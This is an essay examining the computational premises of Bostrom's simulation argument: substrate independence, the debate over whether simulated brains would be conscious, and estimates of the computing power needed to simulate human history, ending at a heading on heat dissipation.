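# The Computational Premises of Bostrom's Simulation Argument: Substrate Independence and Compute Estimates

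## What does the simulation argument assume about minds and computers?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) sets out the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He starts from the possibility that later generations might use very powerful computers to run detailed simulations of their forebears. If they ran a great many, and if the simulated forebears were conscious, then most people with lives like ours would be simulated, and anyone who expects such a future ought to wonder whether they are simulated too. Bostrom concludes that either such simulations hardly ever happen, for one of two reasons, or we are almost certainly inside one.

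Two terms need defining. A posthuman civilization is one that has most of the technology that known physics, and finite supplies of matter and energy, would permit. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, later used the plainer phrase "technological maturity" for this condition. It does not matter to the argument whether getting there takes decades or hundreds of thousands of years. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom's claim is that at least one of these propositions is true:

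1. Almost no civilizations at our level of development become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Proposition 1 covers extinction as well as civilizations that stall, or that collapse and never recover their technology. Proposition 2 requires nearly every advanced civilization to have no rich enthusiasts who would run simulations, or to reliably stop them, because even one could run a great many.

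The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. It corresponds only to proposition 3, and Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, points out that a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a number. He also reports that people who hear the argument often accept it immediately and find it obvious which proposition is true, but disagree about which one it is. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, notes that the 2003 argument is not, strictly speaking, an argument that we are simulated, but that it suggests one, and that most later discussion has been about that suggested argument.

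### The formula

The three propositions come out of a short piece of arithmetic:

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilizations that reach a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the share of posthuman civilizations with an interest in running ancestor-simulations, whether the whole civilization has that interest or only a few members with the means to act on it.
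- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

Bostrom gives little explanation of where this formula comes from. The philosopher David Chalmers fills in the reasoning in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his 2022 book on virtual worlds. If an average of H people live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman, then each civilization contributes, on average, H unsimulated people and f_P × f_I × N simulated histories with H people in each. H cancels when the number of simulated people is divided by the total number of people. Equivalently, there are f_P × f_I × N simulated people for every unsimulated person.

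If one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman and one posthuman civilization in a hundred is interested in running ancestor-simulations, then f_P = f_I = 0.01 and their product is 0.0001. If each interested civilization runs a million simulations (N = 1,000,000), there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated person, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. With the same f_P and f_I but only a hundred simulations each, there is one simulated person for every hundred unsimulated people, and f_sim is about 1%. The two populations are equal in size when N = 1/(f_P f_I), which is 10,000 here, and proposition 3 requires N to be far larger.

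The simulation argument depends on a large N, which Bostrom supports by estimating that a posthuman civilization could run an enormous number of ancestor-simulations with a tiny fraction of its resources. If N is that large, the product f_P f_I N is small only when f_P or f_I is very close to zero. Otherwise f_sim is close to one, so at least one of the three propositions must hold. With a modest N, all three can be false. Suppose a tenth of civilizations become posthuman (f_P = 0.1), a tenth of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations (f_I = 0.1), and each interested civilization runs a hundred (N = 100). Then f_sim is exactly one half, which is not close to one, and neither f_P nor f_I is close to zero.

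A very large N also makes the conclusion less sensitive to mistakes in the formula itself. H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations had about as many people before doing so as civilizations that never run them. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, showed that the conclusion can fail without this condition. If the non-simulating civilizations are populous enough, most people are unsimulated even when most civilizations become posthuman and each of those runs several simulations. One of their two repairs is to assume that the difference in population is not astronomical, and they work out the case where it is at most a factor of a million. That is a mild assumption. If simulating civilizations typically have 100 billion people before the posthuman stage, which is about how many humans have been born so far, the others would need an average of more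 than 100 million billion to violate it. At a steady population of 20 billion, that would take some 100 million years. But the repair works only because Bostrom's N is so large that a factor of a million makes little difference. Chalmers similarly allows for simulations that contain only some of humanity. He thinks they might shift the figures by a couple of orders of magnitude, which does no harm if the margin was already wide.

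Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle", under which someone who knows that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and has no information about whether they are one of them, should have confidence x that they are simulated. Thomas regards principles of this type as relatively uncontroversial, though he notes that the philosopher Brian Weatherson disagrees.

### Four premises

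For N to be large in the sense the formula requires, four things have to be true:

1. The mind premise: running the right program is enough for consciousness.
2. The brain premise: simulating a human brain takes a modest number of operations, an operation being one elementary step of a computer.
3. The environment premise: simulating the world around people adds little to the cost of simulating their brains.
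4. The hardware premise: a posthuman civilization can build computers so vast that the total cost is trivial to it.

Bostrom does not number them like this. He gives the mind premise a section of its own and runs the other three together in a section on the limits of computation. The grouping makes sense, because the three computing premises all bear on a single quotient:

N = operations available / (operations for the brains + operations for the environment)

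A change in one estimate can therefore offset an error in another. If simulating a brain takes a thousand times more computation than expected, and brains account for most of the computation, N falls by a factor of a thousand, and a thousand times more hardware restores it. In the example with N at a million, the computation required could rise a hundredfold before simulated people stopped being the majority. Bostrom believes his own margin is far wider, so he isn't worried about being wrong by several orders of magnitude.

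The brain premise could fail if consciousness depends on detail finer than the firing of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. It is therefore partly tied to the mind premise, because a theory of what consciousness requires also implies an estimate of how much computation is needed to simulate it. If the hardware premise failed, civilizations would know exactly how to simulate their ancestors but lack the computing power to do it often. The environment premise could be wrong by the widest margin. Bostrom grants that nobody could simulate the entire universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics, and he relies on simulators computing only what people would notice. If they could not take that shortcut, the denominator would be the computation needed to simulate a whole universe, and N would be effectively zero.

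Suppose that, for whatever reason, civilizations lack the computing power to run many ancestor-simulations. They might survive, mature, and be keenly interested in their ancestors, yet run fewer than one such simulation each on average. Both f_P and f_I could then be close to one while most people were unsimulated, and all three propositions would be false.

Some definitions obscure the possibility that a civilization survives but lacks the computing power to run simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki loosely describe the posthuman stage as one that includes "powerful simulation technologies", so such a civilization would fall under proposition 1. The 2003 definition of f_I mentions individuals with sufficient resources, which moves part of the problem into proposition 2. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, groups civilizations that lack the technology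 with those that never exist, since both are "unable" to simulate anyone. These classifications affect what a reader may conclude, because proposition 1 usually suggests extinction but could also cover a civilization that flourishes for a million years with computers too small to run the simulations.

Bostrom calls the part of his paper on computing power "not philosophically necessary" and offers it as an incentive to take the rest seriously. That description fits the formula, which holds for any value of N, given its assumptions about population. It fits the next step less well, because he derives the three propositions from the claim that N is extremely large, and he bases that claim on the immense computing power of posthuman civilizations. He describes the argument more accurately in his FAQ, where he writes that it "relies crucially on non-obvious empirical premises about future technological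 abilities". Perhaps he meant in 2003 only that one could skip the estimates and suppose that N is large, but the conclusion would then be conditional on that supposition.

### The premise that hardware cannot rescue

Bostrom's argument assumes substrate independence, the thesis that conscious experience depends on the right computational structure and processes and not on the material that carries them. If this thesis is false, no amount of hardware makes up for it. Bostrom concedes that it is not entirely uncontroversial and takes it "as a given". He needs only a fairly modest version of it. The thesis does not have to be a necessary truth, as long as a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious.

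Suppose a program that matched a human brain synapse for synapse would not be conscious. Nearly every civilization at our level could still become posthuman, nearly all of those could be eager to simulate their ancestors, and each could run a billion such programs. But the programs would contain no observers, so f_sim would be zero, and propositions 1, 2 and 3 would all be false. Summers and Arvan (2021) also conclude, in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, that without substrate independence proposition 3 is false however many simulations posthumans run. They make an exception for real brains connected to a simulated world, as in the film *The Matrix*, but doubt that anyone would set up vast numbers of those to live lives like ours.

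The premise about minds is therefore a separate assumption, not one of the three options. Someone who rejects it need not expect extinction, or expect posthumans to lose interest in their past.

Bostrom and Kulczycki, like the definition above, make consciousness part of the meaning of "ancestor simulation". If conscious simulation is impossible, then no civilization ever runs an ancestor-simulation. The abstract of the 2003 paper states proposition 2 in terms of what posthuman civilizations are likely to run, while the paper's conclusion states it in terms of what they are interested in running. On the abstract's wording, proposition 2 would be true. That saves the three-way claim but makes it much less interesting. Bostrom takes proposition 2 to mean that advanced civilizations converge on some common course, so that virtually none of them contains wealthy individuals who want to run ancestor-simulations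 and are free to do so. Impossibility alone doesn't imply such convergence, because many wealthy individuals could still be trying to run them.

Chalmers would rather put the doubt in the conclusion. He uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would keep simulated people from being the majority, including extinction, lack of interest in making simulations, the impossibility of conscious simulations, and excessive computing requirements. He notes that the last two are reasons the number of simulations in Bostrom's formula might be low. He finds the line between what Bostrom assumes and what Bostrom leaves open "fairly arbitrary", especially for an assumption as far from obvious as substrate independence. He concludes instead that we should be highly confident that either we are simulated, or humanlike simulated beings are impossible, or they are possible but few unsimulated humanlike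 beings will create them. This conclusion is harder to escape than Bostrom's but less informative about the future. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) sides with those who think simulations can be conscious, but he treats the opposing biological views as serious possibilities and expects the debate to continue.

Another way to handle the doubt is to give it a probability. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, starts from the fact that nobody has shown such simulations to be technically possible, so the calculation must include the hypothesis that they are not. He finds that the probability that we are simulated stays below 50%, however many simulations one imagines. This limit comes from giving the two hypotheses even odds at the start. The probability of being simulated is zero if simulations are impossible and may be nearly one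 if they are possible, and the average of the two is just under a half. Someone who started at nine to one in favour of possibility would get a limit of 90% by the same reasoning. The limit equals one's initial credence that such simulations are possible, and assuming more simulations brings the result closer to that limit without raising it.

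## Would simulated people be conscious?

Bostrom needs to assume only that a computer would in fact be conscious if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, for example down to individual synapses. This modest version of substrate independence does not imply that whatever behaves like a person is conscious. His argument would be unaffected if a program passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, but had no experiences.

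Bostrom accepts that chemicals smaller than a synapse, such as neurotransmitters and nerve growth factors, affect thinking and learning. He claims that they change experience only by changing what the brain computes. On this view, if serotonin lifts someone's mood, it does so by altering which neurons fire and when, and a program that simulated the same firings would produce the same mood without serotonin.

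A simulation may have to track individual molecules to reproduce how neurons fire. That would increase the computation needed for each brain, but it wouldn't contradict the premise of substrate independence. The premise is false if brain chemistry contributes to experience directly, rather than only through its effect on firing.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Bostrom does not argue for the premise himself. The best-known argument for it comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states and the inputs determine the next states and the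 outputs. The material of the parts does not matter. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same functional organization, has no experiences. Chalmers calls this copy Robot.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and turn the chip's output back again.
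3. Replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly. Continue until only chips remain. The functional organization stays the same throughout, and so does the behaviour.
4. The person had vivid experiences and Robot has none, so along the way experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.

If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any other we know of, and that it would come at an arbitrary point in the series of replacements.

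If experience faded, someone halfway between the original person and Robot, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have dim experiences. At a basketball game, Joe sees pale pink where the original person saw bright red, and hears the roaring crowd as a distant rumble. But he still talks about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because his functional organization has not changed. Joe is rational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that experience does not fade, in which case Robot is conscious. He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

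Bostrom needs a further step, because Chalmers's Robot has a separate chip for every neuron, while a simulated brain is data that a general-purpose computer updates. To connect the two cases, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's tasks and keep written records of each neuron's state, until a single worker does everything. He thinks that if the causal organization survives among the marks on paper, the experiences survive too, though they would not be the worker's. This step is easier to reject than the replacement of single neurons with chips.

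John Searle, who devised the Chinese room thought experiment, objected to the argument by imagining a patient who goes blind as chips replace parts of his brain. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to correspond to something in the system, but the system's organization has not changed.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that something is wrong with Joe, since his introspection is faulty. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by defining health in terms of functional organization, which assumes what he is trying to show. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, finds the objection understandable but wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument, because something bizarre is plainly going on in Joe's case.

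Mogensen seeks an alternative to both vanishing and fading. Suppose an experience is a brain-wide pattern of activity in nervous tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that what has the pattern is still a brain, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Halfway along, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none, so he is not deluded in the sense of having a dim experience that he mistakes for a vivid one. This account requires two assumptions that Mogensen admits are controversial: that consciousness has vague boundaries, and that conscious brain activity is holistic in the way described.

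The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, denies that behaviour would stay the same. Different materials work slightly differently, so each replacement would shift the timing of some signal by a millisecond or move a hand by a millimetre, and the differences would add up. If behaviour changes along the way, there is no reason to expect experience to stay constant. Chalmers had said in 1995 that his principle would still hold if silicon could not do a neuron's job, because it concerns only systems that share the same organization. This reply does not help Bostrom, who needs duplicates that a posthuman civilization could make.

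Chalmers gives a better answer in his 2024 reply to Godfrey-Smith. He argues that because neurons are noisy, the brain cannot be relying on exact timing, so a simulation has to match it only to within the noise. The simulation hypothesis also does not require a perfect copy of an actual person, since it allows simulations of people who might have existed. This seems right about small differences in timing, but it does not settle whether a computer can have the right kind of process for consciousness at all.

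### The Chinese room and the water pipes

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but by matching shapes according to the rules, he produces answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He is doing exactly what a computer does, yet he still understands no Chinese. The argument is about understanding, not experience, although Searle thinks that running a program isn't enough for pain or love either.

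According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If someone insists that a Chinese-speaking subsystem has formed in his head, he replies that it knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that anyone who thinks the subsystem understands will have trouble denying that the stomach does too, since we can also describe the stomach as processing information.

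The case closest to Bostrom's is what Searle calls the brain simulator reply, which holds that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse and a man opens and closes valves according to a program. The system produces the right answers, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it is absurd to suppose the two together do. He argues that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out the part that matters, the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

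Searle's answer to the systems reply is less convincing here than in the original Chinese room. He infers that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. But people who believe in ancestor-simulations attribute a medieval farmer's experiences to the simulated farmer, not to the computer. Saying that a simulated brain knows only which squiggle comes next also describes it poorly, since it contains a counterpart of everything a Chinese speaker's brain does with a word, including recalling memories. The remaining objection is the intuition that plumbing can't have a mind, but Chalmers points out that it is equally hard to believe that 100 billion neurons can have one, even though they do.

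Searle argues more generally that people who believe programs can think confuse simulating something with duplicating it. His example is that a simulated rainstorm leaves everyone dry, although some simulations do duplicate what they simulate, as when a simulated calculator adds. The neuroscientist Anil Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a simulation is guaranteed to be the real thing only if the real thing is itself a computation. Some people object that a simulated storm would feel wet to simulated people. Seth replies that this assumes simulated people can feel, which is the point in dispute. The rainstorm comparison makes the opposite assumption, so it persuades only people who already think consciousness is more like rain than like addition.

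### What might biology add?

Searle allowed that Martians made of different stuff might be conscious, and that an artificial machine would be if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. He did not say which powers those were. Seth, Block and Godfrey-Smith give more specific answers.

Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He first questions whether what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the signal is also part of the cell's metabolism. Nitric oxide, which carries messages in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, and a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. In a standard digital computation, only the order of the steps matters. A program simulating a brain at a thousandth of its normal speed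 would still perform the same computation, but timing may be essential to a living brain.

These facts weaken the neuron-replacement argument more than they weaken the idea of simulating a whole brain. A chip inside a real brain has to work with real nitric oxide, but a program that simulates everything can simulate the gas too, with some extra computation. Seth would say that simulated metabolism is still not metabolism. He argues that the brain's predictions about the body serve mainly to keep it alive, and that emotions and the sense of self grow out of this regulation. He adds that the same self-maintenance goes on down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own material, as computers do not. This plausibly explains why humans feel what they feel, but it doesn't show that nothing else could feel, and Seth does not claim to have disproved the computational view.

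Anil Seth says that conscious AI depends on consciousness being computation. Leonard Dung and David Reichert both reject this in published responses, according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds. On some theories, consciousness is not computation, but artificial systems could still have it. The objection is fair, but it does little to support Bostrom's argument, because his simulated people exist only as programs.

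Block makes a narrower proposal in his 2025 paper "Can only meat machines be conscious?", summarized in SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025). He distinguishes the computational roles that brain processes play from the "subcomputational" mechanisms that fill those roles, and suggests that consciousness may need the brain's particular mechanisms, such as the chemical half of its electrochemical signalling. If he is right, a program could reproduce every role and still lack experience, which contradicts Bostrom's claim that chemicals matter only through computation. An opponent can reply that the mechanisms are themselves finer-grained computations. Block grants that this may be true for some lower levels, but he thinks there is eventually a level that is not computation, unless the physical world is itself made of information.

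Godfrey-Smith thinks that experience depends on two kinds of electrical activity in the brain. One is the spikes that pass from neuron to neuron, and the other is slower oscillations that spread across large regions as ions move through cell membranes. The oscillations make some spikes more likely and others less, and the spikes also affect the oscillations. A computer that stores the voltage at each point in a table and rapidly updates the numbers would represent the oscillations without having any. In another paper from 2023, Godfrey-Smith says that an artificial system would need different hardware even to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly.

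Chalmers replies that a running computer is more than a table of numbers. Its parts physically affect one another, and their changes can follow the same pattern as the brain's at some level of abstraction. He and Godfrey-Smith therefore disagree about which level matters. The replacement argument supports Chalmers. Godfrey-Smith can point out that every case of consciousness we are sure of involves nervous tissue, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody has yet had a simulated human brain to compare. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, objects that biological accounts often leave it unclear exactly what animals have that computers lack, or why it should matter. The three proposals above do specify what computers lack, but none of them really explains why it matters.

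### Integrated information theory

One prominent theory of consciousness, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, contradicts Bostrom's premise without giving biology any special role. According to the theory, consciousness depends on phi, a measure of how far the physical parts of a system constrain one another's states as a whole, beyond what they would do as separate pieces. Phi depends on the physical hardware, not the program. In an ordinary computer, each transistor responds to only a few others, so the machine breaks up into many small units, each with very little phi, even while it runs a perfect simulation of a brain. But a machine whose components were physically wired to influence one another as neurons do could be conscious, whatever its material.

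On this theory, replacing neurons with chips could preserve consciousness as long as the wiring stayed the same. Consciousness might not survive if one processor did the work of many neurons, because the physical pattern of influence would be gone even if the calculations were correct. Posthumans could still build conscious artificial people, but each would need dedicated brain-like hardware, so we could no longer use a computer's operations per second to estimate how many people it could hold.

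The theory is contentious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that it implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human being, and Tononi accepted that implication.

Summers and Arvan have a related worry about physical structure. They cite evidence that the strength of a neuron's spike matters as well as its presence, and that neurons influence one another through electric fields, which suggests that brains are partly analogue. A digital simulation could represent these analogue processes without having them, as a digital thermometer can represent the expansion of mercury without containing anything that expands. This difference alone shows little, since a digital program can approximate continuous quantities very closely. Their argument relies on panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is a basic property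 of matter, and they do not claim to know that it is true.

### How widely do experts accept the premise?

Bostrom calls his weak version of substrate independence "quite widely accepted". Greene goes further in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, saying that most people who work in the philosophy of mind accept substrate independence. Surveys provide some support for Bostrom's claim and less for Greene's.

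About a third of the 1,785 philosophers who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward functionalism about consciousness. This understates support for Bostrom's premise, because a person can reject functionalism and still believe that the right program would be conscious. Chalmers, for example, designed his principle to be compatible with dualism. The survey also asked whether some future AI systems will be conscious. About 39% accepted or leaned toward this view, 27% rejected or leaned against it, and 29% were neutral. This question is closer to Bostrom's premise, but "future AI systems" could include machines with unusual hardware, and a respondent might think that brain simulations would be conscious but doubt that anyone will build them.

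Consciousness researchers seem more favourable to the idea of machine consciousness. In a survey of 166 of them at conferences in 2018 and 2019, about two thirds thought that machines definitely or probably could be conscious. Again, the question was about machines in general, and people who attend such conferences are not a random sample of the field.

In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, the median researcher gave a 25% probability of conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* mistakenly presents these probabilities as shares of the researchers. None of these surveys asked about a synapse-by-synapse simulation of a human brain. With this much support, the view can reasonably be called "quite widely accepted", but not a consensus.

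### What follows if the premise is doubtful?

Kipping's limit on the probability that we are simulated depends on how likely it is that conscious simulations are possible, and Godfrey-Smith's exchange with Chalmers includes one estimate of this. Chalmers suggested that even a sceptic should give at least 10% to conscious humanlike simulations being possible and 10% to somebody making many of them, which would imply a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts the first 10%, for roughly humanlike experience, which limits his credence that he is a digital simulation to about 10%. His actual credence is far lower, because he thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would create such people in the numbers the argument requires.

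If programs cannot be conscious at all, anyone who is having an experience can conclude that they are not a simulated brain. Hearing someone else state this conclusion is no evidence that they are right, because a simulated person without experiences would reason the same way and say the same thing. If substrate independence is true, we cannot infer from being conscious whether we are simulated. We can infer only that we are not "shadow-people", who are simulated in too little detail to have experiences.

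None of these objections applies to a real brain connected to a simulated world, since it has the chemistry, the rhythms and the wiring. But this is a different proposal from Bostrom's, whose figures are for operations on a computer, and a computer cannot run a living brain. Godfrey-Smith notes that such brains need feeding, and that a convincing hot shower or skateboard crash would require stimulating nerve endings all over a body. Chalmers agrees that purely digital people are probably easier to make in large numbers. A civilization would have to grow about 100 billion brains, and keep each alive for a lifetime, to repeat human history once this way. A million repetitions would take 100 million billion brains.

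## How much computing would human history take, and could anyone supply it?

A civilization with one working program for a human brain could copy it any number of times, and would then need only enough computing power to run the copies. Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed for one brain, one of about 10^14 operations per second and the other of 10^16 to 10^17.

### One brain

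The lower figure, 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He started with the retina because programmers had already reproduced part of its work, enhancing the contrast in an image. In his round numbers, a computer needs about a billion operations a second to do what the retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large.

Bostrom reached the higher figure by counting signals. He took 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each and assumed that every synapse carries about a hundred signals a second, which gives 5 × 10^16 signals a second. That rate is high, since neurons in the cortex fire closer to once a second on average, but the estimate also leaves out most of what happens inside a synapse or along a neuron's branches. Bostrom admits that simulating those details could take more computing. He also expects that a computer could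 do some of the brain's work with fewer operations, because the brain probably uses many redundant parts to make up for noisy ones, and a computer's parts are reliable.

The two estimates measure different things. The 10^14 figure is based on Moravec's program, which does the retina's job without copying its cells, but Bostrom's modest premise about consciousness covers only programs that replicate the brain's own processes. Using 10^14 therefore requires a stronger premise, that doing the same job as the brain is enough for consciousness, so 10^17 is the safer figure.

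The same caution applies to most later estimates, which concern what a brain can do, not what it would take to copy one. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* introduced a 2020 study by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. In *Brain limits*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle calculated from energy use that a brain running on 10 watts can push nerve impulses through at most about 2 × 10^15 steps a second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain passes 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 messages around its network each second.

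Bostrom himself later published much higher figures. In 2008 he and Anders Sandberg wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as software. They put a network of simple spiking neurons at 10^18 operations per second. Modelling the electrical activity within each neuron raised the figure to 10^22, adding the cell's chemistry raised it to 10^25, and following individual molecules raised it to 10^43. Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap expected the necessary detail to lie between 10^18 and 10^25, though two thought that finer detail might be necessary, at least at first. Robert Bradbury (2001), who designed imaginary computers on the scale of solar systems, passed on a figure from the same region in a mailing-list message. He had heard that simulating one second of brain activity would take a petaflop computer a month, which works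 out at 2.6 × 10^21 operations. (The total he wrote down was about a billion times larger, apparently by a slip.)

Work on small brains offers some evidence that the levels that require less computing might be enough. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fruit fly's brain of more than 125,000 neurons, using a very simple model of each cell, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But predicting which neurons respond to sugar is a much easier test than reproducing a human life.

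### Bostrom's footnote

Bostrom estimates the computing needed to simulate all of human history in a footnote. He assumes 100 billion people living 50 years each, at 30 million seconds a year, and multiplies by 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. He gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. But his figures imply 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, so the product is actually 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, fifteen times larger.

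The slip affects the best-known number in the paper. Bostrom says that a planetary-mass computer performing 10^42 operations per second could run an ancestor-simulation by using less than a millionth of its power for one second. At the top of the corrected range, it would need fifteen millionths. Thomas quotes the original sentence, and Gwern Branwen's essay *Simulation Inferences* reuses the original range. The error matters little, because the computer could still simulate more than 60,000 histories a second. Fifty years is also too long for an average life, because so many of those 100 billion people died as infants, so the true total is probably somewhat lower.

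The sum covers only brains. Bostrom treats the computing needed to simulate the senses as negligible, because they deliver at most 10^8 bits per second, and he says in a single sentence that memory is no more limiting than processing. A rough calculation supports him on memory. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes a mechanical memory that would hold about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre. If each brain needs 10^16 bits, about twenty for every synapse, ten cubic metres of this memory would be enough for ten billion people alive at once.

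### A planet's mass or a star's power?

Bostrom's hardware estimates begin with a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer made of sliding rods about a nanometre wide. A knob on one rod blocks or frees another rod that crosses it, and enough of these crossings can carry out any logical operation. Nobody has built such a computer, but one the size of a sugar cube would execute 10^21 instructions per second, enough to simulate 10,000 brains at 10^17 each. Bostrom notes that this size excludes cooling and the power supply, which are the hard part. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives an efficiency of about 10^16 instructions per second per watt, so the sugar cube would draw about 100 kilowatts.

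Bostrom cites Bradbury for the figure of 10^42 and describes a computer with roughly the mass of a large planet. Bradbury's design was a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. In his 2001 message, Bradbury gives 10^42 as the capacity of such a structure and suggests building around a heavier star if that isn't enough. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, thought a single shell might use about 30% of a star's energy. At Drexler's efficiency, that gives about 10^42 instructions per second, which matches Bradbury's figure. A planet's mass may be enough to build the machine, but running it takes the energy of a star, which Bostrom doesn't mention.

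Foresight Institute's *More energy* rounds the sunlight that Earth intercepts to 10^17 watts; a closer value is 1.7 × 10^17. A computer with Drexler's efficiency, running on that sunlight alone, would perform 1.7 × 10^33 operations per second. Bradbury's would perform about 600 million times as many. The table gives the time each machine would need to simulate one human history, counting only the brains.

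| What the program simulates | Operations per second per brain | Time at 10^42 operations per second | Time on the sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function only, scaled up from the retina | 10^14 | 15 billionths of a second | 9 seconds |
| Signals at synapses, upper figure | 10^17 | 15 millionths of a second | 2.5 hours |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 1.5 seconds | 28 years |
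| Cell chemistry as well | 10^25 | 25 minutes | 28,000 years |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 50 trillion years | 3 × 10^22 years |

With a star's power, Bostrom's argument would hold even if he had underestimated the computing needed to simulate a brain by eight orders of magnitude. At 10^25 operations per second for each brain, a computer with that much power could still simulate about 21,000 human histories a year. If experience depended on every molecule, no plausible number of stars would provide enough power.

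A civilization that used only the sunlight reaching its own planet would have much less room for error. At 10^22 operations per brain, it would complete about 36,000 histories in a million years. If one civilization in a hundred became posthuman and one in a hundred of those were interested in running such simulations, simulated people would outnumber unsimulated ones by less than four to one. At 10^25 operations per brain, they would be a tiny minority. The hardware premise therefore depends on civilizations that harness stars, unless simulating a brain takes as little computing as Bostrom's 2003 estimates suggest. Bostrom defines the posthuman stage broadly enough to include such civilizations, and he expects them to build an astronomical number of these computers. Even if each computer needs its own star, a large galaxy has more than 100 billion.

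The case that enough computing power could exist does not depend entirely on Drexler's rods. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Matrioshka Brain* that a structure of Bradbury's type would have 9 × 10^18 times the power of the best supercomputer of the day, or about 10^36 operations per second. That is a millionth of Bradbury's figure, but it would still be enough to simulate human history at 10^17 operations per second per brain in under fifteen seconds.

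Bostrom also mentions the physicist Seth Lloyd's upper limit of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. Lloyd reasons that a system with energy E can take at most 2E/πħ logical steps per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and he takes E to be the whole energy of the mass, mc². *Simulation Inferences* uses this limit to show that even an error of five orders of magnitude would leave enough computing power for millions or billions of civilizations a second (the division actually gives billions to trillions). This is weak support, and Bostrom is right not to rely on it, since nobody knows how to make a kilogram of matter use all its energy for computing.

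### Getting rid of the heat

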